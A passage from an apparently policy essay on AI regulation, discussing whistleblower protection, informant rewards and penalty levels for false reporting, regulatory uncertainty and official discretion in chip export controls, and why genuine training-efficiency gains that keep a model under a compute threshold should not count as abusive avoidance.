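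Employees often know why a company ended a training run or created a subsidiary. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report a violation of the Act or a serious danger to the public. The EU's general whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act. Neither clearly protects someone who reports that a company is avoiding a rule without breaking the law, since the danger may be hard to show. A drafter could extend protection to any report about how a developer concluded that the law did not apply to it.

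Rewards for informants are harder to carry over from tax enforcement to AI regulation. The American tax authority can pay informants 15% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. The same share of New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would be at most $300,000, which may be small compared with what a senior engineer at a leading developer would risk by reporting a violation.

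That fine also looks too low to deter false reporting. In the earlier example, the publishing and reporting duties cost the hypothetical company $5 million. If the company had an even chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $10 million to make lying unprofitable, leaving aside reputation. With the 30-day wait, the cost of coverage was $305 million, so the fine would have to exceed $610 million. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $21 million for this company, enough in the first case but far too little in the second. A legislature that adds an expensive duty should also raise the penalties for false reports.

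### Uncertainty, discretion and honest efficiency

A company that can calculate whether it is above 10^26 operations still can't be sure whether a regulator will designate its model or call its structure abusive. Some companies will respond to this uncertainty by doing more than the law requires. One commenter on the 2022 export rule warned BIS that firms unable to follow it would "over-comply" by stopping legitimate trade. The 2023 revision then extended the controls to many more chips, including powerful gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips, according to the research group CSET. An AI regulator could reduce the uncertainty by answering developers' questions before they train, within a fixed period such as the export rule's 25 days, and by publishing the answers without company names.

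Discretion can also serve political or commercial interests. The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed some four months later and then opened the way for a stronger chip, while Nvidia lobbied for access to the Chinese market. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. He has publicly defended the sales as good for American technology. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS will again decide applications case by case, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not settle which factors BIS will consider.

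The AI Act's designation power has better safeguards. The Act lists criteria, and a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months. Other legislatures could also require officials to publish their reasons and allow a quick appeal to a court. Such safeguards protect the public as well as developers, because without them an official could also decline to designate a model for bad reasons.

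The law should not penalize developers for genuine efficiency gains, though it may still impose duties on them. The better training method in the first example, which needed only 0.7 × 10^26 operations, would save the hypothetical company about $182 million of its $500 million training cost. If the law also required a 30-day wait above the threshold, staying below it would save another $305 million. Designating the model would remove the saving from avoiding the wait but not the saving on training, so the company would still have a strong reason to adopt the method. A fine for avoidance could wipe out both savings. The law should therefore state that adopting a cheaper training method is never abusive in itself, whatever the developer's motive.
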